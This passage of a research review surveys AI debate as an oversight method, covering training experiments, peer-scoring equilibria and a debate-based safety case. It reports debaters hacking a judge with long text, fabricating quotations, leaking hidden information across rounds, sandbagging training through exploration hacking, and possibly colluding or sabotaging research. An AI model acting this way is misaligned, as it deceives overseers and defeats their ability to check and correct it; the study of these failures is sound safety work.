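Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, but the gain was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because several attempts at the same problem aren't independent. The upper limit also comes from a single run.

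The more useful result is that accuracy held up as training continued. The researchers could find each run's most accurate point only because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run and could easily train far past its peak.

### Why accuracy stopped rising

Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, below the accuracy achieved by training on known answers. By then, both players seemed to have stopped improving against earlier versions of each other. Kenton and colleagues don't know why, but two further experiments give a clue. In both, Alice stayed fixed and Bob learned from the known answers. He learned to classify her answers reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob may therefore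 be able to recognise a wrong answer long before he can persuade a noisy or stubborn judge that it is wrong.

Learning to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning maths did. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much larger when models were trained with known answers than with a judge, especially when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to exploit the same judging error on almost every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, learning to fool the judge on a few problems might affect a model's behaviour on many others.

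### Judge hacking as the default outcome

The debate succeeded only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The main experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob in proportion to any excess. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions.

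The evidence supports debate only with a length limit, which the researchers found by trial on a task where they could use an answer key to check whether the limit worked. Without a key, a developer would have to recognise a hacked judge from the transcripts. The limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error at length, even when that would help the judge.

Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an impartial reviewer. He often conceded early in training but rarely later. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Training produced the same behaviour whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice, because he earned reward only for votes against her.

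When the researchers prompted Alice to give wrong answers, she complied at first, but the rewards taught her to ignore the prompt and she reached a similar peak accuracy. When they prompted Bob to mislead a weaker judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the verdicts got worse, although Alice's accuracy improved about as much as before. These are mild tests, since a prompt is probably much easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

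Another 2026 run trained copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to debate easier maths problems before a Llama judge with 8 billion. The author's accuracy rose more than under consultancy, but less than in training with known answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in emphatic language. In a longer version, the critic learned to call the solution correct in its opening speech and attack it in its closing one, when the author could no longer reply.

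This single-seed run resembles the earlier example of the harsh judge. The author still did better by being right, even as the verdicts became less accurate. A developer who needs only the trained author might accept the less accurate verdicts, but one who also wants to use the judge or the critic to check finished work could not.

### When another round helps

Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from letting Alice write a rebuttal when they used the standard judge. Rebuttals had also added little with fixed models. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. This weaker judge remained most reliable in debates with a rebuttal, less reliable with a single critique, and least reliable alone. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the standard judge and one critique, so the extra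 round made up for part of the judge's weakness.

Bob fabricated quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice responded with bold type, capitals and accusations against him. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details after the rebuttal than after the critique alone.

Two simpler changes to the baseline failed. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster reward hacking. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later. Debate therefore did better than these two plausible ways of improving a single-player protocol.

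### Does the critic need to learn?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone. They conclude that the critic has to learn together with the author, although a frozen critic would take less compute and wouldn't learn new ways to fool the judge.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no measurable advantage from a stronger critic in a 2026 experiment that simulated training. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. The model also wrote 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model judged the results. The group simulated training the author by selecting the highest-scoring of ten solutions, and simulated training the critic by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques.

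On the programming problems, selecting solutions more strongly by the judge's score alone made the chosen solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic that simply followed its prompt removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference in any of the three areas.

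The group also tested giving the author extra thinking instead of a debate, with as much computing as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on formal proofs.

The two experiments may have produced different results about critics because they apply different kinds of pressure. Selecting among ten solutions is done separately for each problem, so the author can't learn a trick that works on every problem. In a long training run, Alice can learn such a trick, as well as what a frozen critic tends to miss. But Kenton and colleagues report few details about their frozen critics, and Arcadia Alignment's sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic. The evidence that training the critic helps is therefore still weaker than the evidence that having one helps.

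### The opponent as a regulariser

If an untrained critic is enough, it may help mainly as a regulariser, meaning that it limits optimisation by stopping the author from exploiting the judge's most extreme errors. An image game from 2026, adapted from one that Irving and colleagues used in 2018, tests this idea by varying the agents' strength.

The judge is a small neural network that sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. An agent that sees the whole image names its category, such as the digit 3, and reveals cells to support that claim. In consultancy, the agent chooses all four cells. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the claim.

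A quantiliser controls how hard the agents optimise. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, ranks the actions by how well they serve the agent's goal, and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*. When *q* is 1, the agent follows the trusted distribution. As *q* shrinks, the agent gets closer to always taking the best-ranked action. There are 58,905 ways to reveal four cells, so if all are equally likely under the trusted distribution and *q* is 0.01, the consultant picks from the top 589.

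Quantilisers appeal to safety researchers because they limit how much harm optimisation can add. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so if harm is never negative, expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it was under that distribution. With *q* at 0.01, expected harm could still increase a hundredfold.

The weakest consultant reveals cells at random but names the category that the judge favours on average across all 58,905 possible sets of cells, so its claim is the verdict of an ensemble. With a frozen judge that had trained only on random cells, stronger consultants made less accurate claims on all six sets of images. The drop in accuracy at full strength ranged from 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, because a strong consultant can find the rare views in which an image looks most like something else.

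Accuracy under debate stayed roughly flat. At full strength, it ranged from 4.0 points below the ensemble's accuracy to 1.8 points above it, and was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than consultancy's. Even at the best level of strength, debate beat the ensemble by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. Both protocols remained far below the accuracy possible with the best choice of cells. For ordinary images of handwritten digits, the judge was right 61% of the time with random cells and over 99% with ideal ones.

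### What changes when the judge is trained

The experimenters then trained judges on the evidence that each protocol produces, using the images' true categories. When these judges could see the agent's claim, consultancy and debate were about equally accurate. On handwritten digits, the claims were right 94.4% of the time under consultancy and 93.4% to 94.1% in debates where each side spoke once. When each side spoke twice, accuracy was 88% to 89%, even though the total number of cells revealed was the same.

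The trained judges mostly believed the claim, but when the cells contradicted it, they lowered its score enough that lying usually gave no advantage. Hiding which agent had revealed each cell made little difference, so the judges weren't gaining much from the adversarial structure. Knowing which agent had revealed each cell did help when the judges couldn't see the claim. On digits, with one turn for each side, a judge with this information was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for one without it.

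One scoring rule failed for judges that couldn't see the claims. Under this rule, both agents named a category, and each agent's score depended on how much more confident the judge was in its category than in the other's. When both named the same category, the score was zero whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to choose informative cells. The judges' accuracy fell to about 58%, slightly below their accuracy with random cells. Having the opponent name its category only after all the cells are visible avoids most of this problem. Designers who let both sides give the same answer therefore need to check that agreement doesn't remove the incentive to provide evidence.

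The experimenters conclude that the opponent acts mainly as a regulariser. It keeps the agent away from the views that fool a frozen judge, and an agent that selects evidence at random or a judge that is harder to exploit can have almost the same effect. In the complexity-theory argument, by contrast, the opponent leads the judge to a flaw it couldn't have found alone.

The image game is a poor test of that second contribution because random cells from an image are often informative, while random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. The agents in the main experiments also make no arguments, so they can't break a claim into smaller ones. Training the judge requires true labels, which are missing where oversight is most needed.

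The maths experiments partly fit the regulariser explanation. Alice stopped impersonating the judge once she had an opponent, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that her peak was higher because a reliable judge let her keep learning maths for longer. But Bob pointed out real gaps in her solutions, and the weakened judge did better after a rebuttal, so the content of the speeches probably contributed too. Nobody has separated the two effects.

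### Earlier training on hidden texts

There was already evidence in 2024 that an opponent discourages empty persuasion. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the same kind of reading test as the early experiments with fixed models, with the story hidden from the judge. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each assigned an answer to defend. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers first fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original model sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

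At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and training made it more likely to produce the one that left the judge more confident. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though the debaters were trained only to win. The only earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight, in 2023, produced no such gain. Training a consultant made it more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate.

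Arnesen and colleagues also separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of letting them answer each other. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over the stages of training.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, with an assigned answer | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
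| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from letting the judge hear both sides. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, as after longer ones.

Having an opponent had a clearer effect on what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned habits suited to the training judge.

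Since the debaters had to defend assigned answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate training leads a model to choose better answers. Kenton and colleagues' maths experiments test this.

### Critics trained with known answers

A critic has no incentive to mislead a judge if its reward comes from an answer key. In *MADA-RL* (2026), several generator models answer a question and a critic then gives its own answer. The main part of the critic's training signal is 2(*R* − *a*), where *R* is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *a* is the share of generators that are right. A correct critic therefore gets more when fewer generators are right: 0.5 if three in four are right, and 1.5 if only one in four is. A wrong critic gets −1.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

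*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains one model to answer questions and choose between conflicting answers, again with rewards for correctness. These methods suit tasks such as maths, where a program can check the result. For tasks without an answer key, a designer would have to hope that the critic's skill carries over. The designer might also still need to train the critic to convince a judge, which was the harder task for Bob.

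### Training deeper protocols

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and the same kind of reading questions, and had stronger models answer the leaf questions. The estimator learned from those answers to give accurate probabilities, and the prover earned rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

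Neither role improved reliably. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near one half.

Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, that the protocol is hard to train under the conditions they used. The prover remained almost identical to the original model, so it can't have learned much about exploiting the protocol. It had only about 20 chances to change in the main run, which had at most 100 iterations and an update every five. Guan and Hou list the small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards as limitations, and their experiment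 doesn't test what capable models would learn.

A chain of critiques is simpler, but it requires models to be more skilled than they were in early tests. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had people compare two answers, then two critiques of those answers, and so on. No models were trained. On school maths questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques.

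However, a critique of critiques takes about five times as much effort as one answer. When the researchers spent similar effort on a vote among first-level critiques, accuracy was 87%. Across five tasks with 64 questions each, critiques of critiques beat such a vote by zero to four percentage points, or at most about three questions per task.

When models did all the work, their critiques mostly failed to improve on the original answers. On questions that Qwen2.5 14B often got wrong, it was right only 55.5% of the time when comparing a right answer with a wrong one. When both answers were wrong, it found the right answer 1.1% of the time. Higher levels of critique had almost the same weakness, so a longer chain would mostly pass errors on. Recursive critique needs critics that can reject two bad options, and models would have to learn to do this in training before extra levels could be worth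 adding.

### What each experiment held fixed

These experiments changed different parts of the protocol, which limits direct comparison.

| Experiment | Judge | Opponent | Rounds | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Frozen, standard or weakened | Learns with the author | Critique, with or without rebuttal | Debate needs more training steps |
| Arcadia Alignment | Frozen | Prompted, or best of ten | Critique, with or without rebuttal | Includes a control with extra thinking |
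| Image game | Frozen, or trained on true labels | Searches for the best cells | One or two turns per side | Equal search budget with trained judges |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Fine-tuned, then frozen | Copy of the debater | One or two turns per side | Includes a control with two consultants |
| Guan and Hou | Stronger model answers leaf questions | Learns from those answers | Shallow decomposition | Small models, short training |

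An opponent helped most when the judge stayed fixed and the other debater optimised hard against it. In the image game, training the judge removed most of the benefit. A more capable judge had a similar effect in the smaller maths run, where the protocols led to similar accuracy after the experimenters replaced the Llama judge with a copy of the debaters' own model, which could grade the solutions almost perfectly at first.

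Developers most need a comparison between debate and a better judge that uses the same total resources. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems. The judge also had to read Bob's critiques. Their results show that debate can protect a fixed, weaker judge, but not that debate is the way to do so with the fewest resources when the developer has a stronger judge it trusts.

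## When extra structure makes behaviour harder to predict

A training experiment shows what a few runs produced with one judge and one starting model, but a developer who adopts the protocol also wants to know what the next model will do. A natural measure of predictability is how many behaviours the protocol's incentives allow. If every equilibrium involves the same behaviour, the developer can predict what a model that follows its incentives will do. The rules don't determine which behaviour will appear if the equilibria differ in behaviour or there are many ways to win.

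### Predictable behaviour can still be wrong

A protocol can be predictable without being accurate, and vice versa. Bergemann and colleagues designed rewards to correct two agents with opposed biases. These rewards lead to only one equilibrium, even when the biases aren't opposed. If both agents want repairs 0.2 too large, both make them 0.2 too large every time. By contrast, a reviewer who approves any code that passes its tests may be right 95% of the time, but there are endless ways to write code that passes, and they all earn the same reward.

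A single equilibrium also lets the designer infer the agents' biases from their behaviour. In the same scheme, the difference between the two repairs always equals η times the difference between the two biases. With η at 0.1, repairs that differ by 0.04 imply biases that differ by 0.4. If the biases are equal and opposite, as the designer believes, they must be 0.2 and −0.2.

Uncertainty about an AI's aims raises the human's average loss even when the AI's average bias stays the same. In the example of the fixed cap on repairs, which needed no monitor, the best cap is 0.80 and the average loss is about 0.029 if the actor's bias is certain to be 0.2. If the bias is equally likely to be zero or 0.4, the best cap drops to about 0.72 and the loss rises to about 0.044. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" for how precisely the designer can determine the bias. They find that interpretability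 and average alignment are substitutes in setting the rule, because improving either lets the designer loosen it. But they are complements in value, meaning that improving one makes improving the other more valuable.

### A scoring scheme with several equilibria

Peer scoring, which rewards each agent according to what the others report, can produce more than one equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues illustrate their version with two agents and two equally likely states. In the email service, the two states are a sound release and a faulty one. If the release is faulty, exactly one agent has seen the fault, and it is equally likely to be either. An agent that has seen the fault is type L, and an agent that has seen nothing is type H.

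Each agent then chooses to release or hold. The human gets 1 if both release a sound version or both hold a faulty one, and 0 otherwise. Both agents prefer to release regardless of what they have seen, so without any scheme they always release, and the human gets 1/2 on average.

Under the scheme, each agent reports its type. Both agents must release if both report H, and hold otherwise. An agent that disobeys gets an infinitely bad reward, and another reward term cancels each agent's preference for releasing. The only remaining incentive is the score, which depends on how well an agent's reported type predicts the other agent's report. An agent of type H believes there is a 2/3 probability that the other is also type H, while an agent of type L is certain that the other is type H.

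The score uses the probabilities of the other agent's possible reports, conditional on the reported type. It is twice the probability of the actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. After a report of H, that sum is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. If the other agent also reports H, the score is 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9.

| Own report | Score if the other reports H | Score if the other reports L |
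|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the other agent is honest. An agent that has seen nothing expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An agent that has seen the fault gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Lying lowers the agent's expected payoff by 2/9 in both cases, so honesty is an equilibrium, and the human gets the full 1 when both agents are honest.

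But the same scores support a second equilibrium. Suppose the first agent reports L and the second reports H, whatever they have seen. The first agent gets 1 and would get 7/9 if it switched, and the second gets 1/9 and would get −1, so neither gains by switching alone. One report is always L, so both agents hold every release, including the sound ones, and the human is back to 1/2. Swapping the agents' roles gives a third equilibrium with the same result.

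Bergemann and colleagues claim only that the honest equilibrium exists. They leave robust full implementation, in which every equilibrium leads to the intended outcome, to future work.

Larger rewards wouldn't remove the dishonest equilibria, because they multiply every score by the same factor. An agent loses 2/9 by departing from honesty. In the second equilibrium, the first agent would lose 2/9 by departing and the second would lose 10/9, so the incentive to stay is at least as strong as under honesty. The first agent also scores higher in the second equilibrium than under honesty, where each agent averages 2/3. The method of Qiu and colleagues avoids this last problem under its assumptions, because no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score than honesty does.

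How a pair of agents report early in training can determine which equilibrium they reach. Reporting L gives an agent a higher expected reward whenever the other agent reports H with probability above 5/6. Suppose the second agent correctly reports H when it has seen no fault, but early in training it also reports H in more than half of the cases where it has seen the fault. The first agent then does best by always reporting L. Once it does, the second agent does best by always reporting H, and neither has a reason to change.

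Two copies of one model that always behave alike can't split the roles in this way. But if they can randomise, they have a different bad equilibrium, in which each reports H whenever it has seen the fault and reports L a quarter of the time when it has seen nothing. The human then gets 13/32, or about 0.41, which is worse than with no scheme. Each agent scores about 0.65 on average, only slightly less than the 0.67 for honesty.

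A designer who knows how often releases are faulty could notice the problem by tracking reports of L over many cases. Honest agents produce at least one report of L in half of all cases, agents that split the roles do so in every case, and the randomising copies do so in about a third. Noticing the problem doesn't make the agents honest, but the designer could discard them and start training again.

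The scheme therefore replaces a predictable 1/2 with a chance of 1 and some risk of 1/2 or slightly less. That risk is worth taking here because the simple arrangement did so poorly. If direct evaluation already gave the human 0.9, the same scheme could add at most 0.1 and could lose 0.4 or slightly more.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even a protocol that always reaches the right verdict can leave an AI a lot of freedom. Suppose Alice is defending a safe change to the email service and has ten true arguments for it, but time for only three. She can choose and order them in 720 ways. A second turn with three more arguments raises that to 151,200. All may end in the same correct approval, but each leaves the reviewer with a different picture of the software. Direct evaluation also leaves choices open, since many different changes could pass, but debate adds a text written by an advocate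 who decides what the reviewer reads.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give each debater two objectives. The task objective is what the protocol assesses, usually winning. The latent objective is some other effect of the conversation. They warn that a debater may pursue the latent objective as far as it can while keeping its task performance acceptable. It can do this without breaking a rule or causing a wrong verdict.

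In the paper's worked case, the latent objective is to reveal information about a hidden variable that is unrelated to the question. Mutual information measures how many bits of information about the variable the judge could get from what the judge sees of the debate, beyond what the question already reveals. It is zero if the transcript is unrelated to the variable, and one bit if the transcript settles a yes-or-no matter whose two answers were equally likely beforehand.

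The analysis covers the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which Alice estimates how human raters would answer and Bob can challenge any estimate. The judge can measure the raters' opinion only approximately, so the check must allow a margin. When one human answer has little influence on the result (*K* = 1), the margin is about 0.0017, and halving it would require four times as many ratings, when the number is already huge. Any practical check therefore accepts a range of estimates, and the rules don't determine which one Alice gives.

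Holland and colleagues show that this freedom can let a debater reveal more about the hidden variable as rounds accumulate. The amount revealed in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until nothing is left to reveal. At 0.001 bits a round, a debater would reveal about 0.1 bits over 100 rounds. Extra rounds are usually added to help the judge settle a harder question, but they can also increase how much the debater conveys beyond the verdict.

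It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The measure counts information whether or not the judge notices it, and some of that information could be harmless or useful. The result also comes from a formal model of debate, so it shows what the rules permit, which may differ from what trained models do. But rewards based only on the verdict don't discourage debaters from using their remaining freedom this way. In the maths experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the same reward rule produced some critiques that pointed to real gaps and others that quibbled over wording.

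Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a consistency check that looks for persistent discrepancies across a moving window of rounds. A deviation too small to detect in one round can show up over many, because random errors tend to average out but a steady deviation doesn't. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 rounds has a tenth of the random error of a single round. The check narrows the range of persistent deviations that a winning debater can get away with. It requires more work from the judge but no more sampling per round from the debaters, and it limits only the kind of disclosure they studied.

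A designer can also remove some of the choices. In the sensitive debate of Li and colleagues, Bob draws a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of Alice's argument, so he has much less control over where the debate goes. Alice still decides how to split her claim. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule goes further by specifying which reply counts as an answer to each argument, but it is also more complicated.

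### When training stops short of the intended play

Predictions based on an equilibrium also depend on training reaching it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where its developer plans to use it. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results.

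One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. Developers train the system through debate and keep training it while it is in use. The argument that this is safe consists of four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which both debaters play their best strategies most of the time.
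2. In such equilibria, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of mistakes below a chosen limit during use.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about mistakes has to cover every equilibrium that training might reach, so proving that one honest equilibrium exists isn't enough. In the peer-scoring example, training could reach an exact equilibrium in which the agents hold back every sound release.

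The word "approximate" also allows more behaviour than it may seem to. The reviewers whose reward depends on a later audit earned only 2 more on average by reading carefully than by approving blindly. If training stops improving a model once the remaining gain is 2 or less, blind approval counts as close enough. The developer has to know how large a gain training might miss and how much harm a model could do while staying within that margin.

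Buhl and colleagues worry most about a model that deliberately underperforms in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour that a model tries, so a model can prevent training from strengthening certain high-reward strategies by avoiding them. This is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a good kind of counterargument against unsafe code. Alice's unsafe changes would then keep winning, rewards would level off, and the developer could easily mistake this for equilibrium.

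Rewards can also level off when neither debater is holding back. Lechner and colleagues' opposed debaters could fail to learn even in that case, and nobody knows why Kenton and colleagues' debaters stopped improving. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence about how well the debaters are playing.

The developer needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to get one, but suggest several approaches. One is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice was winning 70% of debates and still wins about 70% afterwards, that is some evidence she wasn't holding back. If her share falls to 50%, the original training had missed strategies that work against her. The test is less convincing when one model plays both parts, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, because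 a model that withholds good arguments as Alice might also withhold them as Bob.

Developers could also sample many answers from a trusted model and use the highest-scoring ones to estimate how much reward further exploration should find. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new methods that examine a model's internals. They see an advantage in framing the problem this way, because the developer only has to show that the model is really optimising for the reward and doesn't have to define scheming or detect it directly.

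The rest of the safety case limits the harm from any remaining unpredictability. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't do much damage. Let ρ be the most damage any one decision can do and *k* the delay before the next round of training. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows at most in proportion to ρ*k*√*T*. With a hundred times as many decisions, the upper limit on the total shortfall would be about ten times as high, so the limit on the average per decision would fall to about a tenth. Developers can't use this limit to predict which decisions will go wrong, so they keep the datacentre offline and reset it.

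The safety case also depends on premises about the debate itself, including that people reliably judge the questions that reach them. Because debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's errors, that premise may become less true as training continues. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines. They hope better techniques will change this, and that several imperfect but independent arguments could together make a decent case.

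### Asking less of the participants

Economists with similar problems often look for simpler mechanisms that require less from participants. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Shengwu Li, 2017) proposed a stricter standard than ordinary dominance. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant could first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

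Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding 100 is a dominant strategy. But to see that bidding 110 is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid, because a bid of 110 might win the painting for 1 while a bid of 100 might win nothing. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder is left, the choice is obvious. At a price of 60, leaving gives the bidder nothing, while staying until the price reaches 100 can't lead to a loss. In Shengwu Li's laboratory experiment, participants followed the dominant strategy more often in the rising auction.

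The audit scheme for reviewers meets only the weaker standard. Careful reading always earns 9. Blind approval earns 10 when the change is sound, which is 70% of the time, and nothing otherwise. It averages only 7, but it earns more than careful reading that often in single comparisons. A model in training would need enough comparisons to learn that reading is better on average, and it might not learn this if the run is short or the auditor is noisy.

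When a critic has found an input that makes the code fail, its choice is easier if the rules give a fixed reward for any such input and a computer confirms the failure, because the critic earns nothing by withholding it. Sensitive debate comes close to the stricter standard for an honest Alice with a true and sturdy claim. If the judge is accurate, she wins whichever subclaim Bob draws, so no other strategy could do better. Bob's position is less clear, because he may miss the false subclaim even if he plays well.

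In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked when a scheme will work regardless of what participants believe about one another. In many settings, such a scheme must make honesty the best choice in every possible case, as long as the others are honest. Peer scoring fails this test because when both agents have seen nothing and say so, each scores 7/9, but either could have scored 1 by reporting L. An agent that has seen nothing reports H only because it thinks there is a one in three chance that the other will report L. If it put the chance below one in six, it would lie. In their recent paper, Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence on exact beliefs might be a reason to look for more robust mechanisms.

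An AI may also be able to do things that its designer hasn't thought of. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies an employer who knows only some of a worker's possible actions. The employer gets the best guarantee against the unknown actions by paying the worker a fixed share of the output. Suppose the worker keeps half of the output, and one known action produces 10 and costs the worker 2. That action leaves the worker with 3, so the worker will choose an unfamiliar action only if it also leaves at least 3. This requires an output of at least 6, which gives the employer at least 3.

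But the guarantee in that model depends on the employer being able to measure the output. If an evaluator has to estimate it, an AI could break the guarantee by raising the estimate without raising the output. Simple rules can also give up some of the best results. In the biased-monitor example, reward design beat the simple fixed cap once the actor was likely enough to be biased.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on how hard the problem is

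Researchers also disagree about whether people can solve the larger problem that oversight protocols are meant to help with. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving held a 90-minute public debate in August 2026, much of it about scalable oversight. Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, and Irving co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and is now chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they begin by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

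A better protocol would not by itself settle a disagreement about institutions. Someone still has to check that training produced the intended play, that the models weren't holding back and that the judges were reliable. A company under pressure to release a model might skip those checks or accept weak evidence, and a sound theorem wouldn't protect it from the resulting mistakes.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also objected to setting AIs against each other, arguing that sufficiently capable AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code and so behave as one agent even when their designers meant them to compete. This is a more extreme version of the collusion problem that Bergemann and colleagues leave open. In a zero-sum debate, the debaters can't both gain reward by cooperating, so the objection applies to AIs that care about something outside the game and can trust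 each other to share it.

Irving is confident that the problem is solvable, but when 80,000 Hours asked him when it would be right to slow down AI development, he answered "Now". In a conversation with the interviewer Tom Reed, he guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to combine some character training with some form of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring.

If that is right, incentives don't have to determine a model's behaviour on their own. In the peer-scoring example, two agents that start out honest have no reason to change, so character training could select the honest equilibrium and the score would only have to preserve it. Monitoring could reveal a pair that had settled into a different equilibrium. But the combination could still fail if training changed the models' habits before they settled into the honest one.

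Irving also acknowledged in online comments that later scalable oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. The absence of such arguments from those experiments is therefore not good evidence that they are rare. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and more datasets that test for them directly.
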